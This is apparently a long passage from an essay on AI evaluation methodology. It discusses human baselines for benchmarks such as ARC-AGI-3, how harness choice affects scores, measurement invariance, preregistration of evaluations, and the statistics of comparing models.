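The system that scores 72 outperforms 84 percent of adults but is clearly worse than a typical professional. A company could correctly call it "above human level" and a critic "below human level" because they are comparing it with different groups. The last two rows differ only in how many people the evaluator recruited. A system can more easily beat the best human tested when fewer people take the test.

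The choice of human comparison group should follow from the claim being tested. The median adult suits a claim about ordinary human ability, while working professionals suit OpenAI's definition of AGI, which concerns economically valuable work. A claim of superhuman ability requires comparison with the best people available, and the evaluator has to recruit them deliberately because a random sample of adults will contain hardly any.

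Sample size also affects the precision of the median. With ten people from this distribution, the 95 percent range of uncertainty for the median is about nine points either way, compared with about one and a half with 400 people. Even with 400, only about four people score above the 99th percentile, so an estimate of that percentile is much less precise.

### How researchers collect baselines in practice

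*HumanVQA* (2026) audited the reports behind 101 benchmarks that test models on images and text. Only 49 included a human baseline. Of those, just one stated a time limit, and one other gave the screen resolution. Readers of these reports therefore usually can't tell whether people had ten seconds per image or ten minutes.

Some benchmarks score AI systems against an answer key instead of people's answers. Ying and colleagues took 30 questions from each of nine benchmarks on subjects such as social situations, irony and moral judgement, and put them to 117 people. On average, people agreed with the official answers 69.7 percent of the time. On one test, which asks whether a remark is supportive, agreement was 45 percent, lower than the 50 percent expected from guessing. A model that scored 90 percent on such a test would look superhuman, but it might only have learned the conventions of whoever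 wrote the key. This problem is less serious in mathematics, where an answer can be right even if most people get it wrong.

Recruitment and access to tools can make a human baseline hard to interpret, even when researchers take care. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) describes a baseline of 424 people recruited through the site Prolific and paid £15 an hour. The researchers included attention checks and disabled copying and pasting. However, they drew participants from a pool with experience of evaluating AI models, and allowed them to consult AI tools as long as they did not rely on them exclusively. This baseline may suit a study of how people and AI work together, but it would be a poor choice for claims about AGI because some of the "human" score would come from AI.

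Low effort from participants can distort a human baseline as much as bad sampling. If attentive people score 80 percent on a multiple-choice test with four options, but a fifth of the participants click at random, the human average falls to 69 percent. A system that scores 72 percent then appears to outperform people.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, already requires much of the missing detail. Its requirements for human baselines are not specific to chemistry or biology. Companies must describe how they recruited people, disclose likely sampling bias and report any important differences between the human test and the AI test. A company without a baseline must explain why and justify another point of comparison.

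### The people behind ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 has an unusually well-documented human baseline. The benchmark consists of 135 short puzzle games without instructions. The player sees a grid of coloured cells, has at most seven kinds of action, and must work out both the rules and the goal. According to the benchmark's own paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), 486 members of the public tried candidate games at a test centre in San Francisco. They received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved. Each person had one attempt of up to 30 minutes at each game. About ten people tried each game, and the designers kept it only if at least two of them finished every level.

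The Foundation says that humans can solve 100 percent of the games, which is true of the group as a whole but not of its typical member. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists results for the 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones. Across all 25, people finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42 percent. Of the 14 people who tried one of the games, 12 did not finish it.

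The earlier ARC-AGI-2 had the same problem. A forum post, *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, points out that the benchmark's human score of "100%" also meant that at least two people had solved each task, and estimates that the average participant solved at most 53 percent of the tasks used to score AI systems. The two-solver rule is lenient. If each person has a one in ten chance of solving a task, at least two people in a group of ten will solve it about 26 percent of the time. Designers who try many such tasks will therefore keep some that nearly everyone fails.

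The pay scheme may also have affected effort. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper reports that a few participants rushed through the games and abandoned the harder ones. The Foundation excluded these sessions and attributed the behavior to a misunderstanding of the incentives. But these participants may have understood the incentives correctly. The forum post had already noted that under the similar scheme for ARC-AGI-2, which paid $5 per solution in a fixed amount of time, skipping hard tasks was the best way to earn money. Paying for a fixed set of games would remove the incentive to skip hard ones, and publishing the baseline with and without the excluded sessions would show how much they affect it.

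#### What a score of 100 percent means

The ARC-AGI-3 score depends on how many actions a player needs. For each completed level, it is roughly

score = (h / a)²

where a is the number of actions the AI system took and h is the median number among people who completed that level. A system that needs twice as many actions as this median gets 25 percent, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1 percent. Later levels count for more, uncompleted levels score zero, and a system can earn slightly more than 100 percent on a level but not overall.

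A system could score 62.7 percent by finishing every level with about 26 percent more actions than the human median (1 / 1.26² ≈ 0.63), or by matching the median on some levels and failing the rest, so the score is not the percentage of games it solved.

The baseline also leaves out people who failed. To score 100 percent, a player has to complete every level about as efficiently as the median person who completed it, and the average tester fell far short of that. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average tester scored 48 percent on the public games. OpenAI benefits from a low human figure, but 48 percent is plausible given how many attempts failed. If the estimate is right, a system that scores above 48 percent on those games beats the average tester.

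### One model, two scores

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7 percent on the semi-private games with the standard harness and 99.9 percent with a harness called the Provider Adapter. (Semi-private games are unpublished but pass through the developer's servers during a test.) With the standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter also kept Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and condensed the history when it grew too long.

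OpenAI had objected to the standard harness in July. It found that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters, so the model had to work out the game again on each turn. When OpenAI changed both settings, the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent on the public games. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's tests of Astra later showed a large gap in the same direction.

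Astra scored 62.7 percent through a minimal interface that is the same for every company's models, so this score is better for comparing models. It also reflects whether a model can decide what is worth writing down. Astra scored 99.9 percent with the memory features that OpenAI built for it, so this score is more informative about the product. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, states that the model "saturates" the benchmark, which is true only with the harness that includes those memory features.

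The Provider Adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people in one important respect, because the testers in San Francisco could remember what they had been thinking a move earlier. Other conditions still differed. People looked at coloured pictures and had a time limit, while models received the grid as text and could reason at length between moves without using any actions.

The 99.9 percent is also the best of six runs at different levels of reasoning effort. This makes little difference, because the other five scored between 96.7 and 98.6 percent. With the standard harness, the scores ranged from 17.5 to 62.7 percent, so anyone quoting one of those scores should state the effort level too.

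#### Fewer actions than the median person

ARC Prize reports that Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and 51.7 percent fewer per level on average, in the Provider Adapter run at maximum effort, which scored 98.6 percent. Astra therefore needed less experience of a new game than people did, even though the comparison included only people who had completed the level. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games.

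An AI system can use fewer actions than people and still cost more. The 99.9 percent run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 per game, whereas ARC Prize paid people about $13 per attempted game before bonuses. Anyone who claims that Astra learns "as efficiently as people" has to specify whether they are measuring actions, time or money.

#### Help from the harness

Even if giving a model its memory back is fair, the *ARC-AGI-3* paper gives a good reason not to allow every harness. A harness built while looking at the games can contain its designers' ideas about how to play, and the score then partly measures those ideas. Researchers at Duke University built a harness this way, using three public games. With it, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 percent on a variant of one game but stayed at 0 on another.

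In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write each game's rules as a program and test it against what happened in the game. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35 percent on the public games, up from 13.33 percent with the standard harness. They also reran any game that scored below 80 percent with a stronger model or setting and kept the better result. This is a reasonable way to see what a harness can achieve, but the results are not comparable with the human baseline, because each person had only one attempt.

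A workable rule is to allow general features that the system has in ordinary use, fix them before anyone sees the test tasks, and keep them the same for every task. If the system can use tools such as code, it needs to be compared with people who have similar tools. ARC Prize let Astra write programs during the games but attributed the results to the model and its tools together, because the human testers did not have even a notepad.

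#### Results since September

Newer models have closed most of the remaining gap when run with provider-specific harnesses, but not when run with the standard one. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 100 percent for GPT-6.2 on November 17 and 97.72 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives the scores with the standard harness.

| Model | Standard harness | Best listed score |
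|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Fable leads GPT-6.2 with the standard harness but trails it on the best listed scores, so the harness affects both which company appears to lead and how close the models are to human performance.

A much smaller system has also done well. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reports a score of 75.56 percent on a competition's public leaderboard with an open model that ran on a single graphics card without internet access. Frieder designed the system for this kind of game, so its score does not show that it would learn other unfamiliar tasks equally well.

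None of these scores shows that a system is an AGI. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, but its games cover only a narrow range of skills. The games have fixed rules, definite goals and no chance events, unlike most work and most of life. The Foundation is developing ARC-AGI-4, which will test whether systems can come up with new ideas. Faisal reports that it should launch in early 2027.

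### Do human tests mean the same thing for machines?

ARC Prize designed its games with AI in mind. Many other comparisons use tests that psychologists and examiners wrote for people. *Position*, a paper by Tom Sühr and colleagues, argues that AI researchers should stop interpreting these tests as measures of human traits in machines. A machine may receive a score on such a test even if the test doesn't measure the same trait in machines as it does in people.

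The designers of a psychological test choose its questions, and decide what a score means, by studying the answers of a particular population. Repeating a string of twelve digits is difficult for people, so their scores reveal something about their memory. But a language model can copy the digits from its input, so a perfect score reveals very little about the model.

Psychologists have a formal condition for using one test on two groups, called measurement invariance:

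F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

Here X is a test-taker's answers, ξ is their ability, g is their group and F is the distribution of answers. The equation means that test-takers of equal ability have the same distribution of answers whatever their group. A mathematics problem that depends on the rules of cricket would violate it, because pupils who don't know cricket would do worse than equally able pupils who do.

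In a simple version, each score is a starting level α plus the ability multiplied by a factor λ, plus noise:

X = α + λξ + ε

Suppose that, ignoring noise, a test score equals α plus λ times ability. Suppose also that λ is 10 for both people and models, but α is 40 for people and 60 for models because models have seen many similar questions. A person who scores 70 then has an ability of 3, while a model with the same score has an ability of 1. Because λ is the same, ten extra points still indicate the same improvement in both groups, which psychologists call metric invariance. But claiming that a model has reached human level requires comparing the scores themselves, so α must match as well.

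To check this, researchers would give the test to many people and many models, estimate α and λ for each group, and see whether the values differ. A suitable population of models is hard to find. *Position* mentions a leaderboard with about 4,500, but many derive from the same few originals, and researchers disagree about whether one model should count as an individual or as a whole population. Most of the direct evidence *Position* cites that human tests fail to transfer to models concerns personality and moral attitudes. For tests of reasoning, it relies more on arguments from principle.

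Burnell and colleagues do not answer *Position* directly, but their focus on results rather than mechanisms suggests they would reply that if a system completes a varied set of unpublished planning tasks better than 70 percent of adults, that is a fact about the system even if it plans nothing like a person. The two sides are closer than the title of *Position* suggests, since *Position* accepts that comparing models with people can be informative, and objects to treating the score as proof of a shared trait.

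The reply works for the tasks in the test but less well for the faculty they are supposed to represent. Psychologists have found that people's scores on different planning tasks correlate, so a person's success at some is a reasonable guide to their success at others. Evaluators have to check whether the same is true of AI systems. Until they have, "better than 70 percent of adults at these tasks" is a safer statement than "at the 70th percentile in planning".

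When a system is better at some subjects than others, its comparison with people also depends on the mix of questions. MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry, according to *Position*. A system might answer 90 percent of the law questions and 50 percent of the chemistry questions correctly, while people get 75 percent on both. The system would beat people with 84 percent averaged over all of these questions, but lose with 70 percent if the two subjects counted equally. Reporting the subjects separately avoids the need to choose a weighting and shows that the system is better than these people at law and worse at chemistry.

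## Fixing hypotheses and analysis in advance

An evaluator who has seen a system's scores in law and chemistry can decide whether it beats people by choosing how to weight the two subjects. Either weighting is defensible, and readers cannot tell that the evaluator chose it after seeing the scores. Preregistration removes this freedom by requiring the evaluator to publish a dated plan of the hypotheses, methods and analysis before collecting data. Readers can later compare the plan with the results.

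### The replication crisis

Psychologists took up preregistration after discovering that many published findings disappeared when other researchers repeated the studies. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, recounts the best-known attempt to measure the problem. In 2015, a group called the Open Science Collaboration reported that 97 percent of the original studies it examined had found a statistically significant result, but only 36 percent of the replications did. The effects were about half as large the second time. (By convention, a result is significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5 percent of the time.)

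A failed replication does not prove that the original finding was false, since the replication can miss a real effect by chance. But the 97 percent is suspicious in itself. A well-designed study usually has about an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect, so even if psychologists had been right every time, roughly a fifth of their studies should have found nothing. Many studies that found nothing probably went unpublished, and in others the researchers probably kept analysing until they found something.

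Each additional analysis is another chance of a false positive. If there is no real effect, one test at the 5 percent level has a 5 percent chance of producing one. With 20 independent tests, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. Twenty analyses of the same data are not independent, so the true figure is usually lower, but it can still be far above 5 percent.

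Even honest researchers can produce misleading results when their choice of analysis depends on the data. Psychologists use the term "researcher degrees of freedom" for the defensible choices in a study, such as which participants to exclude and when to stop collecting data. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken pointed out that the problem can arise even when a researcher runs only one analysis, because different data might have led the same researcher to choose a different one. In extreme cases, researchers routinely search their data for a significant result. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) recalls Brian Wansink's laboratory at Cornell University, which produced popular findings about eating habits. Investigators found that the laboratory had often re-analysed data until something was significant, and journals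 retracted 18 of its papers.

Medicine adopted preregistration before psychology did. The US trial registry ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000 and now has more than half a million entries. Some journals go further with registered reports, in which reviewers judge the plan before the researcher collects data and the journal agrees to publish whatever the results are, which also removes the incentive to find an effect. According to Vaccaro, preregistered studies tend to report smaller effects and more null results than others, as one would expect if preregistration works. However, researchers who volunteer for it may also be more careful in other ways.

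### The choices open to an AI evaluator

Vaccaro lists about thirty degrees of freedom in experiments that treat AI models as participants. Most of them also apply to tests of ability, including these:

| Choice | How it can produce the wanted result |
|---|---|
| Model version | Test several and report the one that does best |
| Prompt | Reword the instructions until the score rises |
| Temperature (how random the output is) | Try several settings and keep the best |
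| Retries | Ask again after wrong answers but not after right ones |
| Parsing (how a program extracts the answer) | Accept extra formats after seeing which ones the model used |
| Exclusions | Drop refusals only if they lower the score |
| Scoring model | Switch to a more generous AI grader |

Many of these choices are reasonable if the evaluator has a good reason for them. For example, accepting any clear answer is a sensible way to separate ability from format. They become a problem when the evaluator makes them after seeing the scores. Even with only two options for each row, the test has 2⁷, or 128, possible versions.

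Claims about AGI often concern the size of a score, which is inflated when evaluators try many prompts and report the best result. If twenty prompts are equally good but each measured score has a random error of about two points, the best score will be almost four points too high on average. An evaluator can also make one company's model appear to lead by tuning the prompt for it and giving rival models a standard prompt.

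To show how much such choices can change a result, Vaccaro tested language models for anchoring, the tendency for estimates to shift towards an irrelevant number. The experiment combined nine models, three kinds of standing instructions, three anchor distances, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers, for a total of 2,430 specifications. On the study's index, 0 means no anchoring and people typically score 0.3 to 0.6. The results ranged from strongly negative, meaning that estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1. A researcher could have reported consistent, humanlike anchoring by choosing three particular models from different companies, or no anchoring by choosing others.

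A careful researcher probably has less freedom than the full range suggests. Each specification used one model and one question, whereas most studies would average over several, which narrows the range. Some of the range may also reflect real differences in how much models anchor. Vaccaro presents the experiment as an illustration and does not claim to have settled whether language models anchor.

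John Horton and colleagues argued in 2023 that preregistration has little to offer when an experiment costs "$1 and 30 seconds". Vaccaro replies that low cost makes preregistration more necessary, because a researcher can search hundreds of specifications without leaving a record. Publishing the code lets others rerun the final version but doesn't show them the discarded ones. Cheap experiments do let critics try other specifications themselves, an advantage over psychology. But some AI tests are expensive, and few outsiders would pay nearly $19,000 to repeat Astra's best ARC-AGI-3 run with a different setting.

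### What to write down

Vaccaro's template begins with the system. The researcher gives the exact model version, the temperature and other settings, and the limits on time, length and retries. The plan also gives the date of access, because a provider can change a model without changing its name. It includes the prompts word for word, with any worked examples, and describes any documents the model can search.

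The next field covers pilot tests. Researchers report how many prompts they tried, on which models, and whether early results shaped the hypothesis. Trying fifteen prompts is normal, but readers should know if the registered prompt was the one that gave the expected answer. The field is also meant to deter researchers from cheating by running everything first and then registering whatever worked. They can still lie, but someone's logs could expose it.

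The researcher then separates confirmatory analyses, which test a hypothesis, from exploratory ones, which look for new hypotheses. For each confirmatory analysis, the plan specifies the primary outcome, the statistical test, the decision rule and how to handle refusals and garbled answers. If an AI model grades the answers, the plan also specifies the grader's version and prompt, and how to handle grader refusals and disagreements between graders.

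Much AI evaluation is exploratory, and some researchers fear that preregistration would discourage such work. People who probe a new model for dangerous behaviour, for example, do not know what they will find, and one verified case is enough to show that the behaviour can occur. Under Vaccaro's template, they need only label this work as exploratory. To estimate how often the behaviour occurs, they then need to test new cases, because the cases that led to a hypothesis cannot also confirm it.

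A further field covers robustness checks. The researcher lists every prompt, model and setting in advance and reports all the results. Testing three models and reporting all three is much stronger evidence than testing six and reporting the three that worked. Any single specification can be criticized as arbitrary, so the researcher can also register a range of specifications and a rule for combining their results, such as taking the average or the worst case.

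The template allows a plan to change if the plan includes the rule for changing it. For example, the researcher might commit to using harder questions if pilot accuracy exceeds 90 percent. Finally, the researcher says where the raw outputs and code will appear and confirms that data collection has not begun.

Registering hypotheses and analyses in advance takes time, and a researcher may later realise that the registered analysis was not the best one. The researcher may then depart from the plan, provided they disclose and justify the change in the report.

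### A worked example

The ten-faculty version of Brockman's claim about Astra includes learning. A preregistration for one part of it, using invented card games, might look like this:

| Field | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis | GPT-6 Astra learns invented card games from written rules at least as well as the median adult |
| System | The September 3, 2026 release at its highest reasoning effort |
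| Harness | The attached instructions and a notepad; no internet, code or human help; one attempt per question |
| People | 400 adults with at least an upper secondary education, a fixed fee, and the same instructions and notepad; each plays six games |
| Items | 60 games that a published program generates after registration, each with ten questions before the player sees the rules and ten after |
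| Primary outcome | (after − before) / (100 − before), where both are percentages of correct answers across all of a player's games |
| Exclusions | Refusals and unreadable answers count as wrong; the analysis omits people who fail both attention checks |
| Threshold | The claim passes if the 95 percent range for Astra's score minus the human median lies wholly above zero |
| Result against the claim | The whole range lies below zero; any other result is inconclusive |
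| Pilot tests | Four prompts, tried on ten games that are not in the test |
| Exploratory analysis | Whether scores fall as the rules get longer |

The primary outcome is the share of the possible gain that was achieved, not the number of points gained. An evaluator who chose between these measures after seeing the results could pick whichever one supported their preferred conclusion.

The program that generates the games needs a starting number, which the plan could specify as the winning numbers of a lottery drawn the day after registration, so that neither OpenAI nor the evaluator could know the games in advance. The plan should also say what happens after an inconclusive result. An evaluator who keeps recruiting people and checking the range until it no longer includes zero will too often succeed by chance, so the plan has to fix how many more people to recruit and when to stop.

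Preregistration does not make an invalid test valid. If the invented games all resemble rummy, the evaluator can follow this plan exactly and still find out little about how well the system learns. A researcher who had preregistered accuracy on BBQ as a measure of social bias would still have obtained a score that partly reflects reasoning. *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling*, a blog post about a similar scheme, concedes that preregistration does not guarantee construct validity, but suggests that it may help researchers notice when their measure no longer matches their question.

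### When the model is already available

In a drug trial, the patients' results do not exist when the researchers register their plan. With a released AI model, a researcher can run the whole experiment in secret, register it the next day and run it again. One way to prevent this is to generate new test items after registration. Thomas and colleagues propose another safeguard, which uses the rapid turnover of models. The researcher develops the experiment on current models, registers it with a rule for which future models qualify, and runs it on the first qualifying model released.

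Thomas and colleagues tried this on two tasks with known answers. In one, models judged whether AI had written peer reviews from 2020, before chatbots were widely available, so the right share was presumably zero. In the other, models read people's food diaries for two consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories. Nobody had tried to change these people's diets, and the second day was lower about half the time. The researchers ran 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models and looked for false effects, such as the second day appearing lower in at least 53 percent of cases. When a combination produced a false effect on one model, it did not produce one on the next in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews and 32 of 44 for the diaries.

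They also preregistered a test of their own method on March 25, 2026. Six days later, xAI released Grok 4.20, the first model that qualified. Seven combinations had produced false effects on the previous model, and six of them failed on Grok.

Most of the false effects in the diary task were probably luck. With 100 pairs of days, coin tosses would reach the 53 percent threshold about 31 percent of the time, and 24 percent of the 184 usable results reached it. A combination that reached it on one model did so again on the next 27 percent of the time, hardly more than the overall rate. Testing on a new model protects against luck because it amounts to a fresh draw, but it protects less well against a prompt that really biases models. In the review task, 12 percent of all results counted as false effects, but a false effect recurred on the next model 26 percent of the time.

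Someone registering on a random day between August 2025 and May 2026 would have waited a median of only 10.3 days for the next eligible model. The eligibility rule must be precise enough for an outsider to apply it to any release. It could, for instance, name companies and exclude small versions. The method suits claims about AI models in general, but it cannot test a claim about Astra itself, which would require new test items.

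### What machine learning has tried

Workshops at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, tried a form of registered report in 2020 and 2021. Researchers submitted proposals without results, then ran the experiments if reviewers accepted the proposals. The workshops led to published papers, but the format did not become standard at the main conferences. In 2026, Vaccaro suggested that conferences consider dedicated tracks for preregistered studies.

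One reason for the lack of interest may be that machine learning already has a safeguard. Researchers train a model on one set of data and measure its performance on another, which they are supposed to use only once. Vaccaro accepts that fixed test sets and standard metrics leave fewer choices than a typical behavioural experiment. But Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, show that important choices remain. They describe an attempt to predict how widely social media posts would spread. Accuracy was close to 100 percent when the task was to predict whether a post would be shared at least ten times, but the same data and model explained only about 35 percent of the variation in the number of shares. Few posts reach ten shares, and if only one in a hundred did, a program that always answered "no" would be 99 percent accurate.

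Hofman and colleagues propose registering in two stages. Before training, the researcher commits to the question, the outcome to predict, the division of the data, the metric and the methods to compare against. The researcher registers again after training but before using the test data, and can experiment with different kinds of model in between. When they asked machine learning researchers to try the scheme on a practice problem, several might have produced biased estimates of their model's performance without it. The study relied on interviews, so it cannot show how often this would happen in real research.

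For a finished model such as Astra, the equivalent commitment would cover the harness and the reasoning effort, because Astra's score on the ARC-AGI-3 games varied widely with both even though the scoring rules are fixed. A company can also choose which benchmarks to report. In *PREP-Eval*, Carro, Burnell and colleagues observe that leading developers say little in their reports on new models about why they included certain benchmarks or whether they ran others. Unlike a fixed test set, a list of benchmarks registered before testing would help address this.

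Several organisations now recommend preregistering AI evaluations. Carro and colleagues note that RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) treats preregistration as a gold standard and that the UK AI Security Institute has said it uses the practice, but they found little guidance on how to do it. Their protocol divides an evaluation into six phases. The evaluator registers the plan at the end of the third phase, before collecting data, and explains any departures from it in the sixth.

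Researchers recommend preregistration much more often than they use it. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) recommends one preregistration before building a test and another before running it. Its reporting system has a field for a link to a preregistration, but the field was empty for all 635 benchmarks in the collection. The collection came largely from existing databases and leaderboards, which may not record such links, so a few of the benchmarks may have been preregistered. Still, the result suggests that a reader who looks for a benchmark's preregistration will almost never find one.

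Some small academic studies show that fixing hypotheses and analysis in advance is practical. *Visible but Not Avoided* (2026) registered each experiment with a hypothesis, a result that would refute it, and a stopping rule. One run ended after 179 of about 2,484 planned requests because the researchers' account had reached its spending limit. They published the answers but did not analyse them because the sample was too small for any registered test. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), a study of arithmetic sign errors, had a separate plan for each model, dated before the researchers ran that model on the reserved data. They used what they had learned from earlier models to set the pass marks in later plans, so the plans are not fully independent of one another.

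Companies may object that a public plan would reveal an unreleased product or spoil secret test items. Carro and colleagues allow evaluators to register privately, for example with a trusted third party. Another option is to publish only a cryptographic hash of the plan, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character. When the company later releases the plan, anyone can recompute the code and check that the text is the same. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) recorded such codes for all its analysis scripts, and the analysis stops if a file has changed. But a hash shows only that a plan has not changed. The paper acknowledges that its plan was written after two earlier studies had already shown the direction of the pattern. A company could also publish hashes of ten different plans and reveal only the one that succeeded, so outsiders need a complete list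 of its registrations.

### Dated criteria and forecasts

A public, dated statement of what would count as success is a weaker form of preregistration. MLOps Community's *Where's Your Pre-registration* (2025), an opinion piece by a former physicist, compares AI benchmarks unfavourably with the search for the Higgs boson, in which physicists specified in advance the statistical evidence they would need to claim a discovery. The piece calls for benchmark designers and AI companies to define success before testing as well.

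The Marcus–Brundage bet fixed its ten tasks and deadline publicly in 2024, so neither side can replace a task because a new model happens to be good or bad at it. But the criteria don't specify which harness a system may use, how many attempts it gets or who judges the result. Many companies will also try the tasks, and if enough systems each have a small chance of passing one through lenient judging, one of them probably will.

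Forecasts add a probability, which makes them harder to refute individually. If someone gives AGI a 70 percent chance of arriving by a certain date, its failure to arrive does not refute the forecast. Over many forecasts, one can score the forecaster by averaging the squared gap between each probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, with lower scores being better. A 70 percent forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not, while a 50 percent forecast always scores 0.25. Few people make enough forecasts about AGI for their average to mean much, and a good average would not show that the predicted events are good measures of general ability.

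A few additions would bring the bet close to a preregistration. For the task of converting mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check, the two sides could agree to draw 100 proofs at random from journals published after a certain date, allow one attempt at each with a named harness, and require 90 successes. They would also need someone to check that the converted statements mean the same as the originals, because a computer can verify a proof of the wrong theorem.

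## Judging whether a newer model has improved, and by how much

A preregistered plan specifies which scores an evaluator will compare, but the evaluator still has to judge whether a difference between them is larger than chance would produce. The arithmetic is short for one model and slightly longer for two. For a series of models released over several years, most of the difficulty is in the measurement scale.

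### One score

Suppose a model answers 400 of 500 items correctly, or 80 percent. If the items are a random sample from a larger set, a different sample would have produced a slightly different score. The standard error is the typical size of that variation. For a proportion p on n items, it is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

which here is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or about 1.8 percentage points. The 95 percent range extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so the evaluator would report 80 percent, plus or minus 3.5 points. Halving that margin takes four times as many items.

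The formula is unreliable for small tests with high scores. If a model gets 27 of 30 items right, the formula gives a range of 79 to 101 percent, but a success rate can't exceed 100 percent. Wilson's method, a standard alternative, gives 74 to 97 percent. If the model gets all 30 right, the formula gives a margin of zero, although a model with a true success rate of 90 percent would also get all 30 right about 4 percent of the time.

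### Two models on the same items

A newer model scores 83 percent on the same 500 items. If the evaluator treats the two scores as separate samples, the standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors, or about 2.5 points. The 3-point gain is 1.2 times that (z = 1.2), below the usual threshold of 1.96. Two equally good models would differ by at least this much about 22 percent of the time.

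This calculation ignores the fact that both models answered the same questions. Items that both got right, or both got wrong, carry no information about which model is better. Say that the newer model alone was right on 35 items and the older one alone on 20. If the models were equally good, each of these 55 items would be like a coin toss, and

z = (35 − 20) / √(35 + 20) ≈ 2.0

The paired test therefore just reaches the threshold with the same data. An exact coin-toss calculation gives such a result a probability of about 6 percent, just above the conventional 5, so the evidence is borderline either way. The 95 percent range for the gain is about 0.1 to 5.9 points. The newer model has probably improved, but the true gain could be almost nothing or twice the measured gain.

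Pairing helps because similar models tend to get the same questions wrong. Two unrelated models with these scores would disagree on about 151 items instead of 55, and the paired test would give 1.2 again. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that on most benchmarks, the standard error of a paired difference is about the same as that of a single model's score. Readers can use this as a rule of thumb when a company publishes only averages. On 500 items, with scores around 80 percent, they have reason to doubt any lead smaller than about 3.5 points.

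A test can also be too small to detect a real improvement. If the newer model is truly 3 points better and the two models' results differ on 11 percent of items, the measured difference will reach the threshold on a 500-item test only about half the time. To raise that to 80 percent, the evaluator needs about 950 items with pairing, or about 2,600 without it. Evaluators should run this kind of calculation, called a power analysis, before the test. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, includes it.

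Official guidance now covers much of this. *Best Practice*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, recommends power analysis, several trials per item and a stated range of uncertainty. It always requires the same scoring for both models, but allows different prompts if the aim is to find the best that each model can do, since a prompt that suits the old model may hold back the new one.

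### Why published margins are often too small

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40 to 60 percent too small. A published margin of error of 3.5 points would then actually be about 6 to 9 points.

The simple formula can understate the margin of error when test items are related. Suppose the 500 items are five questions on each of 100 passages. A model that misreads a passage may get all five wrong, so the test provides less information than 500 separate questions would. If results within a passage correlate at 0.5, the variance is three times what the simple formula gives (1 + 4 × 0.5), and the margin grows from 3.5 points to about 6. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) describes a correction,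 proposed by Miller in 2024, that adds the shared variation within each group to the standard error.

Another mistake is to count repeated runs of the same questions as new questions, which makes the error look too small. Wang separates two sources of noise, the choice of questions and the variation in a model's answers from run to run. Suppose that on a 500-question benchmark, the first adds an error of 0.7 points to the difference between two models and the second adds 1.4. With one run each, the total is √(0.7² + 1.4²), or about 1.6 points. Averaging ten runs reduces it to about 0.8, but no number of runs can reduce it below 0.7. An evaluator who counted the ten runs as 5,000 separate questions would calculate 0.5.

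Repeating runs is still worthwhile, because Wang found that noise in the answers is usually larger than noise from the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions, an unpaired comparison of two models scoring around 50 percent can detect a difference only if it is at least 11 points. With pairing and averaging, 2 to 4 points are enough. If a claim concerns only a fixed list of tasks, such as certain open problems in mathematics, the choice of questions adds no noise, and repeated runs can settle the claim.

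Releasing the best of ten trained versions of a model inflates its score, just as reporting the best of many prompts does. The International Network therefore recommends making all such choices on one set of items and reporting results on another. It suggests, as a starting point, using 70 to 80 percent of the items for tuning and the rest for the final test. This requires a large benchmark, since a final set of 125 items from a benchmark of 500 would have a margin of error of 7 points. Comparing many finished models carries a similar risk. Ten models make 45 pairs, and *evalci* tightens the significance threshold to account for all of them.

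### What a trend across models needs

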